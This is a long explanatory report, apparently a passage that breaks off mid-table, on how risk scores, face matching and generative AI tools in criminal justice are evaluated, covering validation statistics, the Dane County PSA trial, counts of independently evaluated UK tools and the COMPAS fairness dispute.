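# Independent evaluation and human oversight of AI tools in criminal justice

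## What the tools do and what it means to evaluate them

Police forces, courts, prisons and probation services use software to score people for risk, match faces, forecast crime and draft documents. Some of this software is machine learning, but much of it is a points table that a clerk could add up by hand. Here, *tool* means any algorithmic or AI system whose output informs a decision or a document in criminal justice. AI is used at almost every stage of the criminal process, according to a paper from HM Inspectorate of Probation (2026). A mapping exercise led by Northumbria University counted 70 tools in the United Kingdom, 27 of them live.

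Agencies generally present a tool's output as advice that a *reviewer* (a judge, officer, analyst or caseworker) may accept or reject. Under *human oversight*, also called "human in the loop", the agency expects the reviewer to check the output and answer for the decision. Evaluations need to test this checking as well as the tool, because evidence about the tool doesn't show how well reviewers check its output.

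### One case, from patrol to probation

Crime forecasting tools use the places and times of past recorded crimes to produce a map or list of locations where crime is more likely during a given period. Whoever assigns patrols reviews the forecast, which may influence whether a patrol car is nearby when someone breaks into a shop. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) classifies forecasts that direct enforcement to particular places as high risk, partly because more patrols record more crime, which raises the next forecast for the same streets.

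When a shop's camera records a burglar's face, police can load the still into a face matching tool. The tool compares it with a gallery of reference photographs, often custody photographs, and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. An analyst or detective then decides whether any of them is the person in the picture. It may be none of them, because a tool can return a list even when the burglar is not in the gallery.

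Officers arrest a man, and a body-worn camera records the encounter. A report-drafting tool transcribes the audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative. The arresting officer reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

In many American counties, the judge receives a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at the first court hearing. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which helps jurisdictions adopt the PSA, publishes the full scoring method. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges, prior convictions and missed court dates. Staff look these up in databases and add the points to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for new arrest, and a flag for violence. A local policy matches the scores to suggested release conditions. The judge makes the final decision, and usually knows things the PSA leaves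 out, such as the strength of the evidence and the defendant's family ties.

If a court convicts him, the sentencing judge may see a score from COMPAS, a commercial product whose maker discloses little about how it works, or from the LSI-R, a questionnaire-style instrument from the 1990s. The inputs are again mostly criminal history, age and circumstances such as employment, and the output is a risk score or category. A parole board may later get a forecast of whether he will reoffend. Pennsylvania's board has used forecasts from a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. After his release, a probation officer may use another score to decide how closely to supervise him.

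Tools early in this chain supply data to later ones. If a wrong face match leads to a charge against a man, and police arrest him again before that case collapses, the PSA counts the first charge as pending.

### Prediction, judgment and decision

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), a review of research on AI and judging, uses a notation that separates the parts of this process. Y is the actual outcome, such as whether a released defendant commits a new offence. The tool takes recorded facts X, such as age and prior convictions, and produces a prediction Ŷ_M = f(X). The judge also knows X, and notices unrecorded information U, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. The judge's prediction, Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε), is also affected by noise ε, which includes demeanour, fatigue and anything vivid but uninformative. The decision is written D_H when the judge works alone and D_H+M when the judge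 has the tool's output.

An evaluation can measure how close the tool's predictions (Ŷ_M) come to the actual outcomes (Y), whether they come closer than judges' predictions (Ŷ_H), and how judges' decisions with the tool (D_H+M) differ from their decisions without it (D_H). A tool can predict better than chance and still do worse than judges. It can also outperform judges in a simulation but have no effect on decisions in court because judges disregard it.

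Comparing a tool with a human is hard because nobody observes the human's prediction, Ŷ_H. A judge may send a burglar to prison because she believes the crime deserves it, even if she thinks he is unlikely to reoffend. An evaluator who inferred her prediction from the sentence would count that as a forecasting error. The judge's prediction is easier to infer from bail decisions where the law allows her to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, which is one reason so much of the research is about bail.

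Dyevre and Shahvaroughi liken the three questions to the phases of a drug trial, which cover basic safety, then comparison with current practice, then effect on patients. They take the analogy from Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 study of bail decisions. In medicine, though, a regulator reviews the drug between phases. California's SB 36 requires validation of pretrial tools, but its definition of "validate", which Sonoma County (2023) reproduces, covers the tool's accuracy, reliability and bias and does not mention the judge.

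### Four meanings of "evaluated"

A vendor, a county and a university can all claim that somebody has evaluated a tool and mean quite different work.

| Kind of evaluation | What researchers compare | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bench test | The tool's output with known answers, on a prepared data set | Whether the tool performs as well on local people, cameras and records |
| Validation study | Ŷ_M with Y, on data from the place of use | Whether anybody decides differently because of the tool |
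| Impact evaluation | D_H+M with D_H, and the outcomes that follow | Whether reviewers catch the tool's errors |
| Test of oversight | Reviewers' responses to wrong outputs with their responses to right ones | Whether the decisions lead to better outcomes |

A bench test of face matching might use pairs of photographs of people whose identities the testers already know. The usual study of a bail score is a validation. Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025), for example, compares people's scores with the rates at which those released later missed court or faced new charges. Neither kind of study includes the person who reviews the tool's output.

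### What the numbers measure

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a risk score works. Where 5% of people reoffend, a tool that predicts "no" for everybody is right 95% of the time but identifies none of the people who reoffend. Researchers therefore usually report the AUC, the probability that a random person who reoffends has a higher score than a random person who does not. For example, suppose that two of five released people reoffend, with scores of 5 and 3, and the other three have scores of 4, 2 and 1. There are six pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender, and the reoffender has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 3 against 4), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

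AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted probability leaves it unchanged. *Calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, therefore needs a separate check. If a well-calibrated tool assigns a 10% risk to 200 people, about 20 of them would be expected to reoffend. If 40 do, the observed rate is 20%, twice the risk shown to the judge, even if the AUC is high. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration metrics.

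A court cannot act on a ranking without a cut-off, and the cut-off determines who is misclassified. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 released people, 200 reoffend. A tool flags 300 people as high risk, and 120 of them reoffend. The other 180 are *false positives*, 22.5% of the 800 who do not reoffend. If a lower cut-off flags 500 people and catches 160 reoffenders, the false positives rise to 340, or 42.5%. The right cut-off depends on how much unnecessary detention a community will accept to prevent a crime, so no statistic can determine it. The denominator also matters when reading these rates. At the stricter cut-off, the false positive rate is 22.5% because it is a share of everyone who does not reoffend, but 60% of the people flagged do not reoffend.

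All these examples rest on the unstated assumption that everyone was released. Real courts detain some people, which creates the problem of *selective labels*, because outcomes exist only for the people the judge released. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 arrested people and detains 300. Of the 700, 140 reoffend, a rate of 20%. A researcher might assume the same rate for the detained, which would add 60 people and keep the overall rate at 20%. But if the judge detained people because of something missing from the tool's data, such as a threat made in the courtroom, perhaps 150 of the 300 would have reoffended, making the overall rate 29%. The recorded outcomes would be the same in either case, so they can't show which rate is right.

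One way round this is to randomise whether the judge sees the score in each case, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Suppose judges see the score in 1,000 cases chosen at random and don't see it in another 1,000. Let N be the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows N, but randomisation makes it about equal in the two groups. Without the score, judges release 700 people and 560 of them stay out of trouble, so they have wrongly detained N − 560. With the score they again release 700, but 580 stay out of trouble, so they have wrongly detained N − 580. N cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves about 20 fewer people wrongly detained with the score. The researcher learns how much the score changed the error rate without learning the error rate itself. The method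 requires that defendants not know whether the judge saw a score, since knowing might change how they behave.

### A bail score in Dane County

The PSA had a strong record on paper when it was introduced in Dane County, Wisconsin. Its developers had drawn on about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, and researchers immediately validated it on more than 500,000 cases, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. The county and the Access to Justice Lab, a research group at Harvard Law School, then took the unusual step of running a randomised trial, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The commissioner, the judicial officer who sets bail, received the scores and a recommendation in only half of first hearings.

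Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that the score separated people by risk only weakly in this county. People with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. The PSA still changed decisions. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, commissioners granted a signature bond (release without payment) in 45% of cases when they had the PSA and 58% when they did not. Across all cases, 28% of people in the PSA group and 27% in the comparison group went on to new criminal activity, a difference well within chance.

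Griffin and colleagues have two tentative explanations, the weak score and the small deterrent effect of bail itself. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the kind of bail. If that is right, even a much better score would have made little difference, and no validation study could have revealed this, because validation studies don't test whether the bail decision changes behavior.

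The trial also provides rare evidence on how reviewers behave. In an interim set of 1,891 cases that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, commissioners who saw the recommendation departed from it 24.5% of the time. In the comparison group, where they did not see it, their decisions differed from it 30.1% of the time. Much of what a usage log would record as overriding was therefore probably ordinary disagreement that would have occurred anyway. The departures also showed little skill, since access to the recommendation did not significantly reduce commissioners' errors, including in cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and the correct response was to refuse it. Following the PSA mechanically would not have helped either, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. Ben-Michael and colleagues present these figures as an illustration of their method, pending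 the full data.

Critics of human oversight usually worry about *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Dane County's commissioners hardly fit that description, but a reviewer who often disagrees with a tool can still check badly. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are wrong and a reviewer overrides 10. If she overrides the wrong ones, her checking is perfect. If she picks at random, she will catch about one error and override about nine correct outputs. Her override rate is 10% either way, so only somebody who knows which outputs were wrong can tell how well she checked. Identifying the wrong outputs is feasible for face matches, because the candidate either is or is not the person in the picture. It is harder for risk scores, because whether one man reoffends doesn't show if a 30% prediction about him was wrong.

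### Who counts as independent

Readers of any evaluation should also know who built the tool, who paid for the study, who ran it and who controlled publication. Here, an *independent evaluation* is a published study by people who neither built, sold nor use the tool, and whose findings its builders, sellers and users could not veto. Outside funding does not determine whether a study is independent.

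It is sometimes easy to see that an evaluation is not independent. *TRAP-18* is a commercial instrument for assessing the risk of extremist violence. Its lead developer is an author on most of the validation studies and may receive royalties, according to the review *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*. The review alleges no misconduct but cites evidence that developers tend to report better performance than outsiders do. Some sentencing tools have the same problem. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) classed 27 of 36 validation studies as independent, but for two of the tools, Ohio's ORAS and the OASys system of England and Wales, it found validations only by the developers.

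Local studies of the PSA are harder to classify as independent or not. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) examined 4,570 cases in South Dakota with funding from the MacArthur Foundation. Neither the research firm nor the foundation built the tool. The UNM Institute for Social Research prepared *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* for the New Mexico courts and county that use the score. Outsiders did the analysis, so whether the study counts as independent depends on whether the courts and county could have withheld an unfavorable result.

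Dane County falls in between. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the PSA's development, worked with the county and the Harvard lab on the trial. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) disclose in the footnotes of *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that county staff also sent comments and suggested edits on the interim report. This did not give the county a veto, and the lab still published a finding of no effect on outcomes, which nobody involved had hoped for.

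## How many tools have a published evaluation

The Dane County trial tested one tool in one county, while Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, looked for public evaluations of 45 AI tools in the United Kingdom. Seven tools (about 16%) had one, 37 had none, and one had a study under way. But her review, which the Nuffield Foundation commissioned, is mainly about civil, family and administrative justice, and only 3 of the 45 tools belong to criminal justice.

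For criminal justice, Northumbria University announced that it and its partners had mapped a longer list of 70 tools in England and Wales. The announcement gave totals for live tools, trials and vendors, but not for evaluations. Neither project therefore gives the share of tools with a published evaluation across criminal justice as a whole. The Nuffield figures are still useful because they show that the share falls sharply when one considers who did the evaluating.

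### Seven tools out of 45

Sargeant searched government publications, academic work and vendors' documents. She classed 27 of the tools as live, 12 as pilots and 6 as exploratory. The tools include transcription and scheduling software for courts, chatbots that answer legal questions, and two tools that help Home Office staff with asylum cases. Large language models power 28 of the tools. None of the tools scores defendants' risk or matches faces.

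The review did not focus mainly on criminal justice, partly because that field already has a more developed body of research, particularly on policing and sentencing. This suggests 16% may be too low for criminal justice. But Sargeant writes that the conditions she found, including internal evaluation and untested human oversight, exist in criminal justice too. This is her judgment, and she did not count criminal justice tools to support it.

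One of the three criminal justice tools on her list has an evaluation. It drafts witness statements, and Hertfordshire police trialled it. The other two are Ministry of Justice tools for probation staff. One summarises case records and is live, while the other transcribes meetings and is a pilot. Three tools are too few to estimate what share of all tools have an evaluation. Even if they were a random sample, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 91%.

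Sargeant's policy brief gives the review's scope as "civil justice settings", but the full report opens with a sentence about the justice system in England and Wales generally. A reader who stopped there could easily apply the headline figure of 7 in 45 to the police.

Sargeant writes that 22 of the 27 live tools (81%) have no public evaluation, but her appendix, which lists every tool, has completed evaluations for only four of them, so the right number may be 23 (85%). The appendix also lists completed evaluations for 3 of the 12 pilots, a larger share than for live tools. These numbers are small, but they provide no evidence that tools get evaluated as they move from pilot to routine use.

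### Who did the evaluating

Government bodies led three of the seven evaluations, academics carried out three and a vendor commissioned one. The table shows which of them count as independent, judging by Sargeant's descriptions. As defined earlier, independent means that the tool's builders, sellers and users had no veto.

| Tool | Status | Who evaluated it | Main finding | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
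| Caddy, which drafts answers for Citizens Advice staff | Live | The government unit that helped build it | Replies took about 4 minutes, half the time needed to type one | No |
| Asylum Case Summarisation | Live | Home Office | Staff reviewed interview transcripts 23 minutes faster | No |
| Asylum Policy Search | Live | Home Office | Staff saved 37 minutes per case | No |
| Document review software for litigation | Live | An academic, by survey | 85% of the lawyers who replied said it did not save costs | Yes, but it covers no single product |
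| Witness statement drafting, Hertfordshire police | Pilot | Academics | No reduction in call or report times | Yes, if nobody had a veto |
| Magic Notes, which transcribes social care meetings | Pilot | An outside firm that the vendor commissioned | Staff estimated savings of about 7 hours a week | Only if the vendor had no veto |
| Children's law chatbot, Swansea University | Pilot | Academics, apparently its builders | High technical scores, but users rated being understood at 5 out of 10 | No |

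Of the 45 tools, 7 (16%) have a published evaluation of any kind. Three of those evaluations were run by government bodies on government tools, and excluding them leaves 4 tools (9%). Counting only academic studies leaves 3 (7%). Excluding the Swansea chatbot, whose builders appear to have tested it themselves, leaves 2 (4%). The survey of lawyers was about a court pilot for a whole type of software, not a single product, so it should probably be excluded too. That leaves 1 tool (2%), the one in the Hertfordshire study.

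The strict figure could change slightly, depending on who could have blocked publication. Hertfordshire would no longer count if the police or the vendor had that power. If the vendor did not have it over Magic Notes, that evaluation would count despite the vendor's funding. If both evaluations proved independent, the count would be 2 of 45, or 4%.

The result is worse for the 27 live tools, none of which has an independent evaluation of its own under the strict definition. Government bodies ran three of the four evaluations, and the fourth is the survey of lawyers.

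Both of the plainly unfavorable results in the table came from academics outside the organisations that built the tools. Seven tools are too few to rule out chance, and the outsiders may have studied worse tools. But the pattern fits the evidence on violence risk instruments, where developers tend to report better performance than outsiders do. Sargeant also warns that some tools may look effective because of selective reporting.

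Even the loosest count relies on a generous definition of a published evaluation. The Caddy trial had a strong design, in which the team randomly sent each request to Caddy or, as before, to a human supervisor. But the public account is a blog post with selected results. It omits the sample size and methods of analysis, and says that the trial "wasn't without issues". The promised follow-up had not appeared when Sargeant wrote. The Home Office's time savings are self-reported.

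The study still under way is a randomised trial of Housing Helper, a chatbot for people with housing problems, with results due in spring 2027. Change Please, the organisation behind the chatbot, is part of the trial team, so the trial would not add to the strict count, whatever its quality.

### None of the seven tested the human check

Sargeant also recorded whether developers say a person reviews the tool's outputs. They do for 17 of the 45 tools (38%). Another 10 (22%) are recorded as having no human review, and for the other 18 (40%) it is unclear. Some of the tools without review may be among the 16 public-facing ones, where a chatbot's answer can reach the user without a professional seeing it first.

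These numbers come from what vendors and developers disclose about how the tools are meant to be used. A developer can truthfully report that a caseworker reviews each summary even if most caseworkers glance at it and click "accept". Sargeant therefore does not treat the 17 as a measure of how common human oversight is in practice.

She then looked for evidence that human oversight works. Policy and judicial guidance treat it as the principal safeguard, but none of the UK deployment evaluations she identified examines whether it is effective, calibrated or sustainable in practice. On her evidence, none of the 45 tools, including the 7 with evaluations, has a published test of oversight.

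The Home Office came closest when its evaluators asked asylum staff in interviews whether they relied on the two tools too much. None of those who used the summaries felt that a summary had influenced a decision, and the interviews about the policy search tool did not suggest over-reliance either. But people usually do not know when they have missed an error, so interviews are a poor way to detect missed errors. The evaluation notes that these are self-reports and that a full rollout would need continued monitoring.

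An evaluator could have checked the tool better by comparing a sample of its summaries with the interview transcripts, marking the errors and counting how many the caseworkers had caught. Some caseworkers said that summaries without references to the source passages saved them little time. Missing references would also make errors harder to find.

Most of the other studies addressed different questions. The Swansea team ran something like a bench test, and the Magic Notes study and the survey of lawyers collected users' opinions. Sargeant found no study of how an AI-assisted process affected the person whose case it was. This gap also matters for oversight, because an error that a reviewer misses affects that person and may never show up in a survey of staff.

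### Seventy tools in criminal justice

The count of criminal justice tools comes from *PROBabLE Futures*, a Northumbria University research project on AI in law enforcement. Its interim list, *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025), contains 58 tools. Of these, 33% were in use, 38% had been through a trial and 12% were experimental. The researchers could not establish the stage of the remaining 16%. Third-party companies had developed 57% of the tools, and police forces and other public bodies had built 22% in-house.

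By June 2026 the list had grown to 70 tools. Northumbria University counted 27 in live use and about 34 at trial or pilot stage, with 52% coming from commercial vendors. *England and Wales*, an August 2026 article by Statewatch, a group that monitors state power and civil liberties, lists 27 of the same 70 as in active use, 27 as tested in trials and more than a dozen as experimental or of unknown status. The two accounts probably classify some of the experimental tools differently.

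The Northumbria list and Sargeant's review each report 27 live tools, but the two sets are different. Sargeant labels only one of her 27 as a criminal justice tool, so her finding that 22 of them lack a public evaluation cannot be applied to the Northumbria list. The two totals also cannot be added together, because the Hertfordshire witness statement tool appears in both projects.

The Northumbria list also covers a narrower range of tools than this report. Taka and colleagues included only tools that use machine learning, so a points table like the PSA would not qualify. They placed 44 of the 58 tools in community policing and offender management, 37 in intelligence and 43 in investigation, counting a tool more than once if it served several stages. Prison and parole had 6, probation had 6, charging had 2, trial had 1 and sentencing had none. But Fazel, Burghart and colleagues included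 OASys, from England and Wales, in their review of risk tools used at sentencing. Whether sentencing has any tools therefore depends on the definition, and so would the share of them with an evaluation.

Each record in the interim dataset has fields for details such as the tool's purpose, users, developer and deployment stage, but none for evaluation. The closest field lists links to public sources about the tool. Someone could follow those links for all 70 tools, note who wrote each study and produce a count like Sargeant's. This would take a few weeks and would answer the question far better than reusing the 16% figure.

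Taka and colleagues say that generative tools, which produce text such as summaries and witness statements, have had limited evaluation, with Hertfordshire's pilot as the exception. One reason they suggest is that many of the tasks have no agreed right answer. An evaluator can check whether a face match is correct, but two competent detectives may want different things from a summary of the same interview.

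Tools that generate content are also the fastest-growing part of the list. They made up 26% of the 58 tools in the interim report, or about 15, while Statewatch counts 28 of the 70. The number of tools that combine data to predict or profile, including risk scores and crime forecasts, stayed at about 19. Some of the increase may come from better searching or from new functions in old products. Still, the existing research on risk scores covers a shrinking share of what police are buying.

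The team's full report, *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues, 2026), draws on interviews with police, lawyers, officials and technology companies. According to the university's summary, its recommendations include an independent national evaluation of AI tools beyond facial recognition. The wording implies that facial recognition already has some national testing and that the other tools need it.

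### Registers and trackers

An official register of tools would make the counting easier. The UK government publishes Algorithmic Transparency Records, in which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. Sargeant used these records as a source but cautions that they may be incomplete and vary in detail. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, has found far more algorithms in the public sector than the records list.

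The government announced a national register of police AI tools in a 2026 white paper. It was not yet available when Statewatch wrote in August. A government factsheet says the register is "expected to align with FOI exemptions", the grounds on which public bodies may refuse freedom of information requests. Forces could therefore leave out information to protect investigations, commercial interests or national security. Completing the register does not appear to be compulsory, but the government expects every chief constable to do so and promises to act if one does not.

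Those exemptions could distort a count of evaluations. A vendor might claim that a poor test result is commercially sensitive, and a force might say the same about a surveillance tool's error rate. If the register omitted whole tools on these grounds, the tools still listed would probably look better tested than police technology as a whole. If it listed the tools but withheld their tests, police technology would look less tested than it is.

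In the United States, the Evidence for Justice Lab at Georgetown University has launched an interactive tracker to make the use of AI in criminal justice more transparent, according to StateScoop, a news site about state government technology. A list of uses can show what share of tools have been evaluated only if each entry also records whether anyone has tested the tool, who tested it and which version they used. The Justice Department's inventory of AI covers only the department's own agencies, so it leaves out county courts and city police forces, which use tools such as the PSA and report-drafting software.

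There is a lot of American research on risk scores, but most of it doesn't show how many tools have a published evaluation, because reviewers usually start from studies rather than from a list of tools. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues found that 27 of 36 studies (75%) were independent validations. A tool that nobody has studied isn't counted in either number, so many tools could still be unexamined.

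### What distorts the share

Sargeant points out that a tool without a public evaluation may still have had an internal one. The Ministry of Justice, for example, has reported that a transcription pilot in the Probation Service greatly reduced the time officers spend taking notes, but it has not published an evaluation. If 18 of the 37 tools without a public evaluation had been tested internally, the share of tools tested by anyone would be 25 of 45, or 56%. The strict share would still be 2%, because a study that outsiders cannot read does not count as independent evaluation.

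Many tools without a published evaluation may not have an unpublished one either. Statewatch quotes William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, as saying that forces are acquiring powerful technologies "without fully understanding the capabilities". His office found "no evidence" of forces following the national decision-making model for buying new technology.

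Lists of tools probably overstate the share with a published evaluation, because evaluated tools are easier to find. Researchers learn about some tools by reading studies of them. Taka and colleagues, for instance, searched the websites of universities that had helped police develop or evaluate tools. They warn that there may be many more tools in use they do not know about, and they interviewed officers from only seven forces. England and Wales has 43 forces, and *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022) treats them as one of four main parts of the criminal justice system, alongside the Crown Prosecution Service, the courts, and prisons and probation. If Sargeant's list had missed another 45 tools with no evaluation, her 16% would fall to 8%.

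On the other hand, if agencies drop weak tools after testing them but keep using untested ones, the share of current tools that have been evaluated will understate how much testing goes on. In 2020 the Ministry of Justice tried out a chatbot for separating parents. Of 1,121 visitors in 12 days, 26% started a conversation, and only 15% of those continued after the first exchange. The ministry discontinued the chatbot, and it is not among the 45 tools, although this was arguably a case of evaluation working as intended.

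Counting each tool once also hides how widely agencies use it. In Sargeant's list, Caddy, which had reached six Citizens Advice offices, counts the same as an asylum tool used across a national caseload. An evaluation in one organisation may also be of little use in judging the same tool in another. The Department for Business and Trade studied Microsoft 365 Copilot among its own staff and found no evidence that the time staff reported saving had made the department more productive. Legal and policy staff found it less suitable than others did. The Ministry of Justice and the courts also use Copilot, but neither has published an evaluation of it. Copilot could therefore accurately be counted as either an evaluated product or an unevaluated tool in the courts.

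The same choice arises with the PSA. By any reasonable standard, outsiders have evaluated this single tool, but the strong results on the developers' data did not carry over to Dane County. For somebody facing a bail hearing, the relevant evaluation is of the PSA in their county. If ten counties used a tool and only one had tested it locally, the evaluated share would be 100% when counted by tool but 10% when counted by county. Taka and colleagues already record a separate deployment stage for each organisation that uses a tool, so adding evaluations to their dataset could allow a count by place.

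Finally, evaluations can go out of date. The Swansea study dates from 2018 and the survey of lawyers from 2020, and both still count towards the seven. Age matters less for a points table, which stays the same until somebody revises it, although the people it scores may change. Vendors of language models often release new versions, sometimes with little notice, and a new version can be better at some tasks and worse at others. The agency or its supplier can also change a tool's instructions or the documents it draws on without changing the underlying model. Sargeant could identify the type of model behind only 13 of the 45 tools. For the other 32, an outsider who found a favorable evaluation would struggle to tell whether the evaluators tested the version in use today.

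## Validation studies of risk scores

Risk scores have a far longer record of evaluation than the tools on Sargeant's list. Researchers have published validation studies of risk scores for more than 20 years, and two teams have reviewed those studies.

### How a validation study works

Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use risk scores centred on the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which dates from 2001. *Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 of these scores, seven of them in use. The study is not independent, because its authors work for the Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for the scores, but its steps are typical of validation studies.

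Craik and colleagues used two samples, people on probation on 30 June 2018 and people who started a community sentence in the next six months. Having both groups helps because risk falls the longer somebody goes without offending. A man halfway through his sentence may have gone a year without offending, and a score that ignores that year will tend to rate his risk too high.

Researchers must also choose how long to follow people. The studies in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* followed them for anything from six months to more than ten years, and more people reoffend over longer periods. Some people return to prison during the study for reasons other than reoffending. Counting them as people who did not reoffend would understate the reoffending rate, so Craik and colleagues used survival analysis, which counts each person only for the time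 they were free to reoffend.

Researchers also have to define reoffending. Craik and colleagues counted convictions, which leave out every crime that the police do not solve. Many American studies count arrests, but some people who are arrested did nothing wrong, and the number of arrests depends on where police patrol. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes such as missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

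A risk score may depend on the assessor's judgment. A probation officer completing OASys decides whether a person has suitable accommodation or a drinking problem, as Hamilton and Ugwudike (2023) explain in *A 'black box' AI system has been influencing criminal justice decisions*. Two officers may therefore score the same person differently. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues looked for measures of agreement between assessors. They found none for OASys, and the values for other tools were mostly between 0.70 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

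Researchers compare scores with outcomes to check ranking and calibration. Craik and colleagues measured ranking with Harrell's C-index, which is similar to the AUC but allows for people reoffending at different times. Seven of the 11 scores were well calibrated and two were slightly miscalibrated. The other two, which predict sexual offences, were badly miscalibrated, and both underpredicted. One of these, for offences involving indecent images of children, still ranked people better than any other score.

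Finally, researchers repeat the checks for women, ethnic groups and other subgroups, since a good average can hide poor results for a smaller group. Hamilton and Ugwudike cite a study of OASys, based on a 2007 sample, in which the predictors were less accurate for women and for people from ethnic minorities.

### What the reviews found

Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, found 11 studies of six pretrial instruments in the literature up to December 2018. That is few for such widely used tools, since about two thirds of American counties in a survey they cite reported using a pretrial instrument. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

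Fazel, Burghart and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2021 for validations of 11 tools used at sentencing and found results for nine. In independent studies of more than 500 people, the AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

Although the ranges are similar, Desmarais and colleagues call the pretrial results "good to excellent", while Fazel, Burghart and colleagues call the sentencing results poor to moderate. Much of the difference is in wording. On a scale given in the R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, an AUC of 0.64 is "good" and anything from 0.71 up is "excellent". Fazel, Burghart and colleagues chose not to label individual results this way because researchers use different cutoffs. Whether an AUC of 0.65 is good enough depends on how a court uses the score.

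The table below tallies the studies that Fazel, Burghart and colleagues list. They found 36 studies, but the second column adds up to 41 because three studies tested more than one tool.

| Tool | Studies | With a developer among the authors | Independent, more than 500 people | Median AUC in those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-99 (sexual reoffending) | 12 | 1 | 4 | 0.66 |
| LSI-R | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0.65 |
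| PCL-R (psychopathy checklist) | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0.62 |
| PCRA (US federal probation) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.73 |
| LS/CMI (related to the LSI-R) | 4 | 1 | 1 | One study only |
| COMPAS | 3 | 1 | 1 | One study only |
| HCR-20 (violence) | 2 | 0 | 0 | None |
| OASys | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |
| ORAS (Ohio) | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |
| IRAS (Indiana) | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| NVRA (nonviolent offences) | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

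Even in the best-studied part of the field, 5 of 11 commonly used tools had no large independent validation. The record looks weaker still when measured by participants instead of studies, because the independent studies included only 30% of the 597,665 participants. Almost half of all participants were in the two OASys studies, both conducted by the tool's developers.

The biggest gap in the evidence is calibration, which only 2 of the 36 studies reported, both for Static-99. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the other, the ratio was 1.3, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96, so the tool could be predicting anything from slightly too few reoffenders to almost twice the actual number. No study in the review compares predicted and actual rates of reoffending for the other eight tools.

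Fazel, Burghart and colleagues also judged 14 of the 16 large independent studies to be at high risk of bias. Ten relied on records from only one state or region, so a person who moved away and reoffended would be counted as not having reoffended. Other studies left out some of their participants or had too few reoffenders. The reviewers concede that their checklist comes from medicine and may be too strict for research on crime. But the number of people who moved away would matter even under a more lenient standard.

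### Studies by developers

In 2013 Singh, Grann and Fazel reported that studies of violence risk tools found much better prediction when a tool's designers were among the authors, a pattern they called authorship bias. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues report further evidence of it, but their evidence is thin. Part of it is that the only Static-99 study they class as a developer's had the highest AUC. That study had only 475 participants, and small studies of Static-99 tended to report higher AUCs whoever wrote them, so this one study cannot separate the effect of authorship from that of size.

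Developers can reasonably argue that a tool works better in their hands because they know the manual, train their assessors well and test it on the kind of people it was meant for. This explanation is usually called fidelity. If it is right, their results are honest but still a poor guide to how the tool will perform in an overworked probation office. A court that wants to know how a tool will perform locally should discount the developers' figures whether or not fidelity explains them.

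However, the same small Static-99 study was one of the two that published calibration figures, which the great majority of independent studies did not. Craik and colleagues also published bad results about their own ministry's scores, so insiders can report failures. But readers have no way to know about the failures that insiders do not publish.

Independence is also harder to code than it looks in the table. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues name Helmus as an author of the revised Static-99, yet Helmus co-authored two of the four large Static-99 studies they treat as independent. Reclassifying those two would cut the independent total from 27 to 25. One of them is the study with the ratio of 1.9, so a developer's involvement did not produce a favorable result there.

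Outsiders do few validation studies of risk scores, partly because government agencies pay for most of these studies and many agencies commission the developers to do them.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, published the best-known outside evaluation of a risk score. It obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges in the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, about 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants had a low score, compared with 48% of white defendants.

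Northpointe (now Equivant), the company that made COMPAS, responded that a given score meant much the same thing for Black and white defendants. Those whom the tool labelled higher risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups, a property researchers call predictive parity.

Both claims can be true of the same data. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
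|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
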